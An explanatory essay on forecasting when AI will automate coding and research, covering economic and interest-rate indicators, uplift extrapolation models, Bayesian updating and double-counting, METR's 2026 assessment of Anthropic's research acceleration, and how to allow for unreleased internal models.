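Economic figures appeal to people who distrust benchmarks. Revenue is the best of them, since customers don't pay for a benchmark score and revenue has no maximum the way a test does. But it lags new abilities by months, and it can understate or overstate progress. If a company halves its prices and sells twice as much, its revenue stays flat while use of its models doubles. A company can also earn a lot from office software without getting any closer to automating research, so revenue is better evidence of whether AI is useful than of when a SAR will arrive.

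Employment responds later, and it also changes for many reasons unrelated to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations. If AI caused that drop, then AI can replace some junior staff, which people with long timelines also expect. GDP responds even later, and may not change until after the point of no return.

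Interest rates could in theory do better, because they depend on what investors expect rather than on what has already happened. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish built an argument on this. (EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect the available information.) People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save, since an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save. Either way they save less and borrow more, and real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, go up. In a standard model,

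real interest rate = *ρ* + *δ* + *θg*,

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance that everyone dies, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer.

With impatience at 1%, growth at 2%, *θ* equal to 1 and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If AI raised growth to 10%, the rate would be 11%. With ordinary growth and a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it would be 8%. Long-term real rates in early 2023 were far below these levels, so Chow and his co-authors concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within about thirty years. Anyone who disagreed could bet on rates rising.

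Long-term interest rates respond only weakly when investors think a jump in growth is unlikely. If investors are certain that growth will jump to 10% in ten years, the 30-year rate in the model rises from 3% to 8.3%. If they think the jump is only 10% likely, the rate rises to about 3.3%, because they price bonds mostly for the case where growth stays normal. A central bank can move rates by that much in an afternoon. Long-term real rates in the United States did climb later in 2023, but the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation and heavy government borrowing are enough to explain the increase.

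Later evidence hasn't helped the argument much. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall after a release and stay lower for weeks, the opposite of what the argument predicts if each release brings transformative AI closer. In their model, the falls mean that investors expected less growth or saw less chance of an extreme outcome, whether extinction or enormous wealth. But rates would also fall if people saved more because they feared losing their jobs to AI, and the huge loans that fund the AI building boom push rates up whether or not AGI is near. If both a rise and a fall can be read as a sign of AGI, interest rates shouldn't change a forecast much in either direction.

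### Comparing the indicators

The right mix of indicators depends on the milestone. Time horizons and success on real research tasks are the best guides to when an Automated Coder will arrive. For a SAR, tests of open-ended research matter more, even though few exist.

| Indicator | How early it moves | How well it separates rival hypotheses | Noise | Saturation and gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
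| Time horizon | Weeks after a model's release | Fairly well for coding, poorly for research taste | High for the newest models | Needs ever longer tasks |
| ECI | Weeks after a model's release | Reveals a speed-up but not its cause | Moderate | Slow to saturate; developers can train for its benchmarks |
| Pretraining loss | Before release, if the lab publishes it | Poorly; it missed most progress from 2023 to 2025 | Low within one lab, high between labs | Unknown floor; easy to game if it becomes a limit |
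| Success on a lab's own research tasks | Early, if the lab publishes it | Well | Moderate, because the mix of tasks changes | The lab chooses what to release |
| Trials of developer speed | Months after a model's release | Well for coding, in principle | High | Fail once developers won't work without AI |
| Tests of open-ended research | Later, closer to a SAR | Very well if agents succeed | Very high, with few cases | Hard to game; slow and expensive |
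| Lab revenue | Months after new abilities | Weakly | Low, apart from price changes | No ceiling; hard to fake |
| Employment and GDP | Late | Weakly | High | Hard to game |
| Real interest rates | Early, in theory | Weakly; even the direction is in dispute | Very high | Hard to game |

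## Turning a new measurement into a revised date

A forecaster still has to convert a reading from any of these indicators into a date. Someone who learns that AI has doubled programmers' speed doesn't yet know when AI will replace them, and the assumptions used to get from the speedup to a date can matter more than the measurement. The AI Futures Project explains its reasoning in unusual detail, so most of the good examples come from its forecasts.

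### Extending a trend

In August 2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* introduced a model with only three parameters for predicting when a leading lab will have an Automated Coder (AC). It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the labs' software engineers. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the team works with uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate. If *U* is the uplift today, *A* is the uplift that an AC would provide and *T* is the doubling time, then

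time until AC = *T* × log₂((*A* − 1)/(*U* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2x for the present uplift, 20x for an AC and 5 months for the doubling time. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028. Changing one parameter at a time gives these dates:

| Change | Months from August 2026 | AC arrives |
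|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| AC at 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The uplift at AC matters least. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the median in the team's full model, adds less than four months. The present uplift is a bigger concern than the doubling time. Doubling the doubling time would double the whole wait, but nobody knows the present uplift to within a factor of two. METR's follow-up trial with developers gave 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thinks is too low, while an Anthropic staff survey in April gave 4x. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, an AC is 13 months away if the present uplift is 4x and 44 months away if it is 1.04x.

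The 5-month doubling time is partly a judgement too. Anthropic's surveys gave an uplift of 1.25x with its September 2025 model and 4x with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. Uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold in that time, doubling about every two months. The team lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then lengthened it again, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who both sensed slower growth. The two survey figures also aren't quite comparable, because the earlier one is a median for some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean.

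Changing one parameter at a time also understates the uncertainty. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), Greenblatt says that when he decides AI is further along than he had thought, he also expects faster progress. An uplift of 3x with a doubling time of 3.5 months gives July 2027, while an uplift of 1.2x with a doubling time of 7 months gives June 2030.

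The same problem arises when a new measurement comes in. Suppose a reliable survey in January 2027 finds an uplift of 4x, when Kokotajlo's numbers predicted 3x. If uplift was already higher in August than he thought, the doubling time stays at 5 months and the AC date moves from May 2028 to February 2028. If uplift was 2x in August and has grown faster since, the doubling time falls to 3.2 months and the date moves to September 2027. One survey can't distinguish these explanations, but repeating it a few months later would help.

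A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post raised the more basic objection that no speed-up, however large, shows that a company could do without its programmers. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding instantly and people do the other 5%. The company works 20 times as fast, but it would finish nothing without those people. The team's full model avoids this problem by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that eventually reaches 100%. That assumption may well be right, but surveys of uplift can't confirm it until very few tasks are left for people, and by then an AC would be close anyway.

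### Combining several trends

The full model projects the growth of effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI model, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. It also needs an estimate of how much effective compute an AC requires. The team estimates that requirement from coding uplift, from time horizons and from revenue, and calls these its anchors.

Each anchor involves a guess about what the world will look like when an AC arrives. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AC would need from three years to one in April 2026, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, which moves the date about six months earlier at his estimate of four months per doubling.

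For revenue, the team observed that the leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the ECI, but it expects growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. At sixfold a year, reaching ten times today's revenue takes 15 months and reaching a hundred times takes 31. The date therefore depends heavily on how much revenue the forecaster thinks a company with an AC would have. The team gives uplift the most weight because it is clearer how much uplift an AC implies.

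The model makes a forecast from each anchor and takes a weighted average. Suppose the chance of an AC by the end of 2027 is 40% using uplift, 30% using time horizons and 20% using revenue, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. The combined forecast is then 33%. An average like this can never be more confident than the most confident of the three forecasts, even if they all agree.

Kokotajlo went slightly further and raised his confidence a little, because he was struck that all three anchors gave him basically the same answer "independently". How much that agreement should count depends on whether the anchors could all be wrong for the same reason. If each has a typical error of 12 months and the errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of 7 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average's typical error is almost 11 months, so using three anchors is hardly better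 than using one.

The correlation is probably high. All three anchors depend on the same projection of effective compute, so if data centre construction stalls, all three dates will be too early. The same people also chose the parameters for each anchor, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland had seen the simplified model's results before he set his uplift numbers.

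Three forecasters with the same model and anchors ended up much further apart than the anchors did in Kokotajlo's hands. These were their overall forecasts for an AC in August:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

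Some of the spread comes from adjustments that forecasters make outside the model. Lifland adds time for shortages of training data and for mistakes that nobody has spotted. He did the same with the group's previous model, which gave December 2028 for a similar milestone. His own forecast was 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030, but he thought that was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

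### Grading an old scenario

A forecaster can also write a detailed, dated story about the future, wait, and measure how fast the world is moving through it. The team did this with *AI 2027*, which it published in April 2025 and which has an AC arriving at about the start of 2027. If the world is following the story at a constant fraction of its pace, then

new date = publication date + (date in the story − publication date)/pace.

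In August 2026 the team judged that reality was moving at 70–90% of the story's pace, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. Kokotajlo used 75%. At that pace, the story's 21 months become 28, which puts an AC in mid-2027. The date would be March 2027 at 90% and October 2027 at 70%. Earlier in the year, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) had put the pace at 65%, which would give December 2027.

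The main virtue of this method is that the authors published their predictions before seeing the results. But they still have to decide what to grade. Their worst miss was on public attention to AI, which they had expected to grow much more than their chosen survey showed. This counts against the story's accuracy, but low public attention doesn't slow AI progress, so it makes little sense to include that miss in the pace used to estimate when an AC will arrive.

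A wrong starting estimate also makes uplift awkward to grade. The AI Futures Project says it overestimated uplift in early 2025, before METR's first trial showed developers working more slowly with AI. Suppose the story had uplift rising from 1.3x to 1.6x in a year, while in reality it rose from 1.1x to 1.3x. Real uplift would only just have reached the story's starting level. But the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) would have tripled, while the story had it doubling. The team admits that its grade is arguably too harsh for this reason.

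Stretching the dates also assumes that events will happen in the story's order, which looked doubtful by November. Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that AI was already speeding up research as much as the story had predicted it would about five months later. On that measure alone, 24 months of the story's progress had taken 19 months, a pace of 126%. The formula would then put an AC in August 2026, but no lab was known to have one. Naam argues that the real research tasks AI can handle are far shorter than the story predicted. A single figure for pace therefore hides that the speed-up had come early while some of the abilities that were supposed to cause it were late.

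### Filtering simulations

The AI Futures Model can also use a measurement directly. It draws its parameters at random from ranges that the forecasters consider plausible, simulates the years ahead, and repeats this many times. When a measurement arrives, the team discards the runs that don't match it and looks at what happens in the rest.

Keeping only the runs that match a new measurement applies Bayes's rule by counting. Suppose that AI improves slowly in 900 of 1,000 runs and quickly in the other 100, and that a new measurement matches 9 of the slow runs and 21 of the fast ones. The share of runs with fast progress then rises from 10% of the original 1,000 to 70% of the remaining 30.

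In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues filtered their runs using METR's report. METR had guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's 1.9-fold speed-up. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, the team took the AI-attributable acceleration, the factor by which AI's help speeds up AI progress as a whole, to be 1.7x. Among the runs that had reached 1.7x by November, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was February 2027.

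The team then also required the runs to show an acceleration of 1.2x in May. This moved the SAR date later, even though 1.2x is further evidence that AI was speeding up research, because it removed runs that were growing faster. In a run that went from 1.2x in May to 1.7x in November, the extra speed doubled every 3.3 months. In a run that was still at 1.1x in May, the extra speed had to double every 2.1 months to reach 1.7x by November, and such a run would usually get to a SAR sooner. Filtering on November alone keeps both kinds of run, so a forecaster who filters only on the newest figure can get a date that is too early, even if the figure is correct.

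Filtering can also imply things that nobody has measured. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Halstead cited some evidence for this, preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts, though only on tasks with verifiable answers. But OpenAI's researchers still rated people above their agents on taste. If AI's taste is worse than in the surviving runs, something else explains the speed-up and the February date is too early.

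Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods, which gave later dates:

| Method | SAR arrives | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered simulations, November figure only | February 2027 | The model's structure is right |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | Progress keeps its recent pace but doesn't speed up further |
| Uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 | July if AI automated almost nothing a year ago, December if staff reports of uplift are accurate |
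| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 | The trend continues without further speed-up |
| Staff reports of uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff are accurate and growth stays exponential |

### When a surprise should discredit the model

Filtering gives an answer as long as a few runs match the new measurement, even if the model is badly wrong. Kokotajlo's August version was the most aggressive of the three, yet it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November. The matching runs therefore came from a part of the model that nobody had much reason to examine. The low probability may also have been a reason to discard the model.

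Giving a low probability to a result that then occurs isn't enough to discredit a model. If a perfect model makes 20 independent predictions, there is a 56% chance that at least one result will land in the top 4% of its predicted distribution. A result counts against a model when another model predicted it better. Suppose a forecaster had given a rival model a 10% chance of being right, and the rival gave a 40% chance to an acceleration of at least 1.7x, compared with the first model's 4%. The likelihood ratio is 40/4, or 10. The odds on the rival go from 1:9 to 10:9, and its probability rises to 53%.

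The 10% has to be an honest estimate of what the forecaster thought before the news, because a model that fits the result perfectly is easy to invent afterwards. If such a model should have had a prior of only 1%, its probability would rise to just 20%, even if it gave the result a 100% chance.

A better rival model can point to a later date. For example, AI may have become very useful before it was very capable, speeding up research by taking over routine work while people still supplied the ideas. A model based on that explanation might give a SAR only a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If filtering the old model alone gives 80%, weighting the two models by their new probabilities gives 48%.

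Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in both their parameters and their model's structure but reached no firm conclusion. The choice between changing the parameters and changing the structure can matter more than the data. In December 2025, for example, switching to the new *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* had moved the team's median by about three to five years.

The 1.7x figure combines an uncertain measurement with a guess, though everything above treats it as a fact. METR would not be surprised if the overall speed-up were 1.3x or 3x. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the method of analysis, and was 1.4x with other developers' models included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much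 of the evidence outsiders can't see is open to several plausible readings.

The 80% share is also in dispute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that a company with more productive researchers has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, because ideas are worth little until someone tests them. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the speed-up below half. At exactly half, the AI-attributable acceleration would be 1.45x, which would have been less surprising under the August model.

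To see how much this weakens the case against the model, suppose that METR had a 70% chance of producing an estimate this high if the true figure was at least 1.7x, and a 15% chance if it was lower. The old model then gives the estimate a probability of

0.04 × 70% + 0.96 × 15% = 17%,

and the rival gives it

0.40 × 70% + 0.60 × 15% = 37%.

With a 15% chance of a falsely high estimate, the likelihood ratio drops from 10 to about 2, and the rival model's probability rises from 10% to only 19%. With a 5% chance, it rises to 31%. The chance of a falsely high estimate matters so much because, if the old model is right, most estimates this high would be mistakes.

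Forecasters disagree even more once they convert the acceleration into uplift. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that AI has made algorithms improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, the researchers' contribution must have grown by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about 10x because the easiest ideas get used up sooner, and notes that this fits the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls.

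Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds such figures hard to believe. Even a 7x speed-up would imply that Anthropic would sooner fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about trade-offs of this kind, their answers implied an uplift of only about 1.3x over working with an older model. With Kokotajlo's other August parameters, an uplift of 10x in November 2026 gives an AC in April 2027, while 1.3x gives May 2029. (Both figures cover research in general, and the uplift for coding alone is probably higher.)

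### Counting the same evidence twice

A forecaster who interprets METR's report correctly can still become far too confident by counting it several times. Within days of the report, several well-known people announced that they expected very capable AI much sooner. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes these announcements as responses to METR. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people most worried about AI risks as a small world and the report as their most influential new evidence. Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help or comments, and Kokotajlo had already based his uplift estimates partly on Greenblatt's and Lifland's views.

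In the first example of Bayes's rule, a likelihood ratio of 3 moved the forecaster from 20% to 43%. Suppose the forecaster then reads three revised forecasts that rely on the same report and multiplies the odds by 3 for each. The odds become 81:4, or 95%. The other forecasters do add some information, because they may have checked the reasoning or know things that the first forecaster doesn't. If each of their forecasts is worth a ratio of 1.2, the right answer is 56%.

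Successive estimates from one company can also lead a forecaster to count the same evidence twice. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic had published speed-up estimates of at least 1.5x and then about 1.7x before METR arrived at 1.9x. The three figures come from largely the same benchmark scores, with a few newer models added each time, so they shouldn't be treated as three separate reports of a growing speed-up. A forecaster should replace the old estimate with the new one and decide what likelihood ratio the whole set of scores deserves. If that ratio is 3, and they have already multiplied their odds by 2 for an earlier version, they should multiply by only another 1.5.

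The methods in the November table overlap in the same way. Most of them depend on METR's estimate or on other data from Anthropic, so it is weaker support than it looks that nearly all of them point to 2027. Sceptics face the same problem. Naam's short task horizons and Tadepalli's uplift of 1.3x both use figures that OpenAI released about its own researchers' work, so both arguments are weaker if those researchers are unusual.

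## Allowing for evidence that outsiders have not seen

Every figure in those calculations became public because a lab published it or gave outsiders access. A forecast based only on such figures reflects the labs as they were some months ago. To correct for this, a forecaster has to estimate how far public knowledge lags behind the labs and decide how much to believe people who say they have seen more.

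### How far behind the public is

Anthropic's Claude Mythos models are an example of the delay. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei says that Anthropic first had models of this class in February 2026. It offered them only to a limited set of partners until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. Anthropic had such models about three months before METR added Mythos Preview to its time horizons in May, and about four months before most customers could try one.

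Some models are never released. In August Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2", more capable than anything it sold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training two more, Models 3 and 4, between August and October. METR's report revealed them on November 5.

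Anthropic's risk reports are the regular channel for such news, and they are slow too. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the August report, published on the 14th, covered events only up to July 15. According to SiliconANGLE, a new report appears every three to six months. If reports come six months apart and each takes a month to publish, the latest one is between one and seven months out of date, or four months on average. If they come three months apart, the average falls to two and a half months.

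An acceleration takes longer to notice than a new model because it shows up only across several models. Suppose a lab's benchmark scores normally rise 15 points a year, and a typical model lands 3 points above or below the trend. If the pace doubles, scores will be only 2.5 points above the old trend after two months, within the usual scatter. After five months they will be more than 6 points above it, and people will start to take the change seriously. This delay affects the lab's own staff as well as the public.

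If the public is always four months behind, public data will be late but will show the right rate of progress. If the delay is growing, public data will also hide an acceleration. Suppose the models a lab releases at the start of a year were trained one month earlier, and those it releases at the end of the year were trained five months earlier. That year's releases then cover only eight months of internal progress. If the lab has sped up by a factor of 1.5, those eight months contain as much progress as twelve months used to, and the public sees no change.

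People can make the opposite mistake when they add internal models to a chart of public ones. If the chart plots older models by release date, four months after training ended, and the newest model by the date its training ended, a one-year gap between an older model and the newest represents sixteen months of progress. The lab then appears to have sped up by a third even though its pace hasn't changed.

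### What the public record suggested

In the spring of 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd looked for signs of an AI acceleration in public data, including revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he found that the combined revenue of the leading companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The combined growth rate would have risen even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sped up, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, which made Anthropic a larger part of the total.

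Combined revenue growth can accelerate in this way even if each company grows at a constant rate. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Todd therefore thought the crucial question was whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold a year once it made up most of the total, and only later data could show whether it could.

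The models' scores were also ambiguous. As Zvi concedes, someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the same rate. Anthropic's August report was consistent with that. It put Mythos several months ahead of the old trend but did not attribute the jump to AI's help with research.

Even the evidence from Model 2 was mixed. It scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Zvi takes that gap to be about a month of progress. Model 2 did much better on CoBench, an internal test of how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. It scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully substitute for its research staff. Zvi guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal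 work and didn't bother to give it many general skills. If so, a general index like the AECI was a poor guide to how much Model 2 could help with research.

The later internal models made the one-off explanation much harder to defend. After a one-off jump, new models should improve at the old rate from a higher starting point, but these continued to improve at the faster rate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), these unreleased models are why METR estimated 1.9x when Anthropic had estimated 1.7x. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure, so the extra models mattered mainly as evidence that the faster pace had lasted.

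Anthropic's public account was also behind. By August the company was less sure that progress had not doubled, because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements. METR read the public risk report, a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

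### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff assessed Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They wanted to know whether its progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to prevent further acceleration. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of its algorithms' efficiency over time, figures on computing power and headcount, and its own forecasts for a future model. They also saw internal surveys, counts of code written, and spending on AI agents, and they conducted about 15 interviews. The interviews left out some especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a few requests for data.

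METR had reasons to expect that Anthropic's progress had not accelerated greatly. Research usually gets harder as people use up the easier ideas, and AI progress has depended heavily on growing computing power, so a large acceleration would probably need a remarkable increase in something else. METR's researchers still disagreed after seeing the evidence, but most of those on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

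METR's plausible range for the overall speed-up is 1.3x to 3x, which is wider than its confidence interval for the AECI, 1.5x to 2.8x. A confidence interval covers only the scatter in the scores, not the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing.

METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though it thinks other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025. The argument described earlier, that more computing power for *experiments* explains much of the change, could therefore still be right.

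In October AI was still mostly an assistant. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. METR also saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

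Most of METR's caveats concern what the index measures. The AECI covers well-specified tasks that a program or another AI model can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. If the normal rate were a quarter higher than the one METR used, the speed-up would be about 1.5x instead of 1.9x.

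Other errors would instead make progress look slower than it is. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and an average over the whole year would miss part of that rise. METR also found that the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world, as may have happened with Model 2.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions. It could also disclose, and did, that Anthropic had made cuts and that METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

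Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, defended the cuts on the day the report came out. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he said that sharing exactly what is driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and might show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

This is a good reason to hide the methods behind the speed-up but a weaker one to hide its size, because a competitor learns little about training a model from a more precise growth rate. Yet the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Zvi repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then read the full report without competitors getting it.

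METR had already used the redacted evidence when it settled on "about twice as fast". Zvi reads METR as hinting that this evidence strengthens the case for acceleration, but a reader who accepts METR's estimate and then raises it because the best evidence is secret counts that evidence twice. It makes more sense to treat the redactions as a source of uncertainty, because outsiders could not catch the mistake if METR misread the hidden material.

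### What insiders say

Anthropic's staff described a much larger effect than METR did. In informal Slack polls, people using the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't translate directly into a gain for the company.

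The second problem can be large. Suppose AI makes staff 12 times as fast at half of their work and does nothing for the rest. A job that used to take 100 hours now takes 50 hours plus a little over 4, so they finish it only 1.8 times as fast. If people answered the poll with only the faster half in mind, an honest "12x" would be compatible with METR's estimate.

Self-reports have also misled before. The developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.4. Dividing 12 by 1.4 still leaves more than 8, so most of the gap between the polls and METR's figure must come from larger errors or from what the question measures. Changes in the answers may be more useful than their level. Staff had reported about half as much for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The doubling is real if they exaggerated by the same factor both times, but we can't be sure of that from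 low-effort polls.

Sceptics had rejected smaller numbers than these. *wunan's shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong, concerns an earlier Anthropic document in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. According to the thread, if these figures were accurate, even the most aggressive scenarios would have underestimated progress. One commenter did not believe the figures, citing METR's trial.

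METR has been equally critical of surveys that point the other way. Anthropic's February risk report used a staff survey to help argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report had missed the possibility that AI might speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it. METR still accepted the report's conclusion, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field of research since its release.

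Insiders had also been making public statements for months. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more (*Import AI 455*, 2026). In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Statements like these are the basis of Zvi's criticism of people who made large revisions in November.

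The obvious reply is that AI companies benefit when people think their technology is about to transform the world, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Clark also says he reached his view from publicly available information, so he isn't reporting secret evidence. And informed people really were surprised. By Zvi's own account, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

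Likelihood ratios make this disagreement more precise. Suppose a forecaster begins with a 30% chance that progress at a lab has sped up substantially. Insiders have a 90% chance of making dramatic statements if it has. Someone who distrusts them thinks there is a 60% chance that they would do so anyway, while someone who trusts them puts that at 20%. If METR's report deserves the 70% and 15% used for it earlier, a ratio of about 4.7, their forecasts will move like this:

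| | Before | After insiders' statements | After METR's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusts insiders | 30% | 39% | 75% |
| Trusts insiders | 30% | 66% | 90% |

Both of them are reasoning consistently, and METR's report should move the distrustful one further. Zvi's criticism is fair to people who gave the insiders' statements no weight. Whether it is fair to everyone else depends on how often insiders talk like this when nothing unusual is happening. A forecaster can check that by collecting insiders' older, dated claims and seeing how many came true.

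A company that wants investors may overstate how much AI helps its research, but it may understate this in a risk report, because crossing a safety threshold creates obligations. The estimate in Anthropic's August report turned out to be too low. This may have been due to an early cut-off date and tests that were no longer useful, not deliberate understatement, but a forecaster who had lowered the estimate further to correct for hype would have made it less accurate. Whether forecasters adjust a claim up or down should depend on what the speaker gains from that particular statement.

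Specific numbers deserve more weight than general impressions, since a company has more to lose if somebody checks them. Even so, the 80% share of code is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems. Anthropic also reports that each engineer now merges more lines of code per day, after four years with no increase. But AI may write longer code than necessary, and a higher line count doesn't show whether the research has improved.

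### Estimating what is hidden now

Hidden progress depends on how long a lab has been working out of sight and how fast it has been going. If a lab is four months ahead of what the public can see and is moving at 1.9 times the old rate, it is about seven and a half months ahead by the old standard. Since nobody outside knows either number, the forecaster should try several combinations. These are for a lab that no outsider has inspected recently, and the probabilities are only illustrative:

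| Situation | Probability | Time out of sight | Pace | Hidden progress, in months at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little is hidden | 30% | 1 month | 1x | 1 |
| Similar to Anthropic in 2026 | 55% | 3 months | 1.9x | 5.7 |
| Long lead, very fast progress | 15% | 6 months | 3x | 18 |

The average is about six months, and nearly half of it comes from the least likely row. For many purposes the rows are more useful than the average. Suppose the forecaster thinks public models are twelve months of old-rate progress away from an Automated Coder. The table then gives a 15% chance that one already exists, while using the average would suggest that none does yet.

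The lab's silence should reduce the 15% estimate. If the lab had an Automated Coder, there might be a 50% chance that a credible report of it would have come out by now, through an announcement or a leak. If it didn't, there might still be a 5% chance of a credible but false report. The likelihood ratio for seeing no report is therefore 50/95, which lowers the probability from 15% to about 8.5%. Silence is fairly weak evidence because labs have no general duty to disclose what they have built.

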